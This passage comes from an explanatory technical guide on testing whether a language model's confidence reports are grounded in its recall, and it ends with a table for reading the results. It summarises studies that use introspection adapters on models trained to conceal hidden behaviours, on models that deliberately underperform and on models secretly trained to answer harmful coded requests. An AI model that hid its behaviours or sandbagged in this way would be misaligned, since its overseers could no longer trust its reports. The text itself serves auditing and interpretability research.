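| The canal's history without any date | Little change | No change | Rises |
| Facts about an unrelated subject | No change | No change | No change |

Teaching the model a wrong date separates recall from truth. If its reported confidence is grounded in the strength of recall, that confidence should rise even though the answer is wrong. If the judge reads only text and the model still answers "1859", the judge's score stays the same, so a rise in reported confidence can't come from following the judge. If the judge is a probe, the new training may also change its score, so the developer needs to record both changes. The unrelated facts are a control for general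 damage, since fine-tuning can shift a model's confidence on everything.

If the model can now recall the new date reliably but still reports 40%, that is strong evidence against grounding. If the reported number rises, and only for the facts the model has learned to recall, that is the best evidence of grounding among the tests so far.

### Implanting the behavior to be reported

Testing a model's reports of its confidence requires checking whether each answer is right. Researchers can avoid this by implanting a behavior in the model and asking it to report that behavior. Because they know what they implanted, they can check the report without a judge's estimate.

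Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned nearly 700 copies of a model to have different behaviors, such as mentioning tidal pools in every context or downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single set of LoRA weights, the introspection adapter, to make any copy describe its own behavior when added to it. They tested the same adapter on models they had not used to train it. Since the adapter and the questions stay the same, a report that changes to match each model's behavior must depend on something in that model.

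AuditBench is a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were trained not to confess them. With the adapter, 50 of them described their behavior correctly. An AI agent investigating the models identified the behavior 59% of the time with the adapter's help and 53% with the next-best method. The adapter also worked on seven of nine models that people had secretly trained to answer harmful requests written in code, although its training had included no such models.

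When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to models with nothing implanted, it often produced false reports of behaviors from its training data. In one test, 33.0% of the responses from two models that deliberately underperformed described such behavior, but so did 15.8% of the responses from AuditBench models that did not underperform. The difference is evidence that the reports depended on the models' behavior, but any one report could easily have been false. Tests of confidence need the same comparison, between facts the model has learned and facts it has not.

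Reports were also less reliable for behaviors the model had before the adapter's training began. For two such behaviors, the adapter described them correctly in 8 to 10% of responses, compared with 22 to 26% when the researchers added the same behaviors later. A model's ordinary knowledge also exists before anyone trains it to report its confidence, so success with recently implanted facts may overstate how well it reports older ones.

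The same design could test reports of confidence. A developer could train each of many copies of a model on a different set of invented facts, train one adapter to state which questions each copy can answer, and apply it to new copies. The developer would know which facts each copy was trained on, and would need only a quick check that it had learned them. A drawback is that the developer must train a large number of models before the test begins.

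Even a correct report of an implanted behavior might not come from the process that produces the behavior. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence of a shared cause. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for invented characters, each with hidden preferences over five features of a product, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. They never trained it to describe those preferences. Early in training, its choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

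They then built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For every model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. To check this with an intervention, they kept only the weight matrices most important for one task and tested them on the other. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the trained effect.

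This supports a shared cause in the accurate reporters as a group. It can't establish whether a single model's reports are grounded, because the two groups' similarity scores overlapped. Low similarity is weak evidence against grounding, since the method may miss the relevant connection. Atkinson and colleagues also raise the possibility that an accurate reporter with low similarity is a "correct confabulator", whose description is true but comes from another source. The method is most useful to developers for comparing many models trained in two different ways.

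### Combining the results

No single test can identify a grounded report, so the developer has to look at the pattern of results across several tests. The table assumes that the developer has run the controls described above. The developer should separate the results by topic, since the model's reports may be grounded on some topics and not others.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion | How firm it is |
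|---|---|---|
| The report repeats the judge's mistakes even when the model's answers vary, and stays the same after the model learns the facts | Imitation of the judge | Firm for the topics tested |
| The report repeats the judge's mistakes mainly when the model always gives the same wrong answer | Imitation, or a state that misleads both judge and report | Ambiguous until the developer teaches new facts |
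| The report corrects some of the judge's mistakes, but a second model does equally well and new facts have no effect | Better use of topic or wording than the judge makes, without grounding in recall | Fairly firm |
| The first and second models do equally well on all questions, with no other test | No demonstrated privileged access | Ambiguous about grounding, because agreement between the models can hide private information |
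| The first model does better on factual questions where the two models differ in correctness | Private information probably reaches the report | Ambiguous about which state causes the report |
| Neither model does better on mathematics problems where they differ | No sign of private information about mathematics | Ambiguous about grounding, because a report can depend on a state that outsiders can also infer |
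| The report follows a patch at the position where the model states its confidence | The figure depends on the hidden state at that position | Ambiguous about recall, because topic information would have the same effect |
| The report rises for every question after the model learns new facts | A general shift in confidence | Ambiguous until the developer repeats the test without the shift |
| The report rises when the model learns a right or wrong date, but not when it learns only the history | Grounded in the strength of recall | Firm for the facts tested, although the report can still be wrong about the truth |
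| The same rise occurs, but a second model predicts correctness equally well on ordinary questions | Grounded, with no practical advantage over an outside observer on those questions | Fairly firm |
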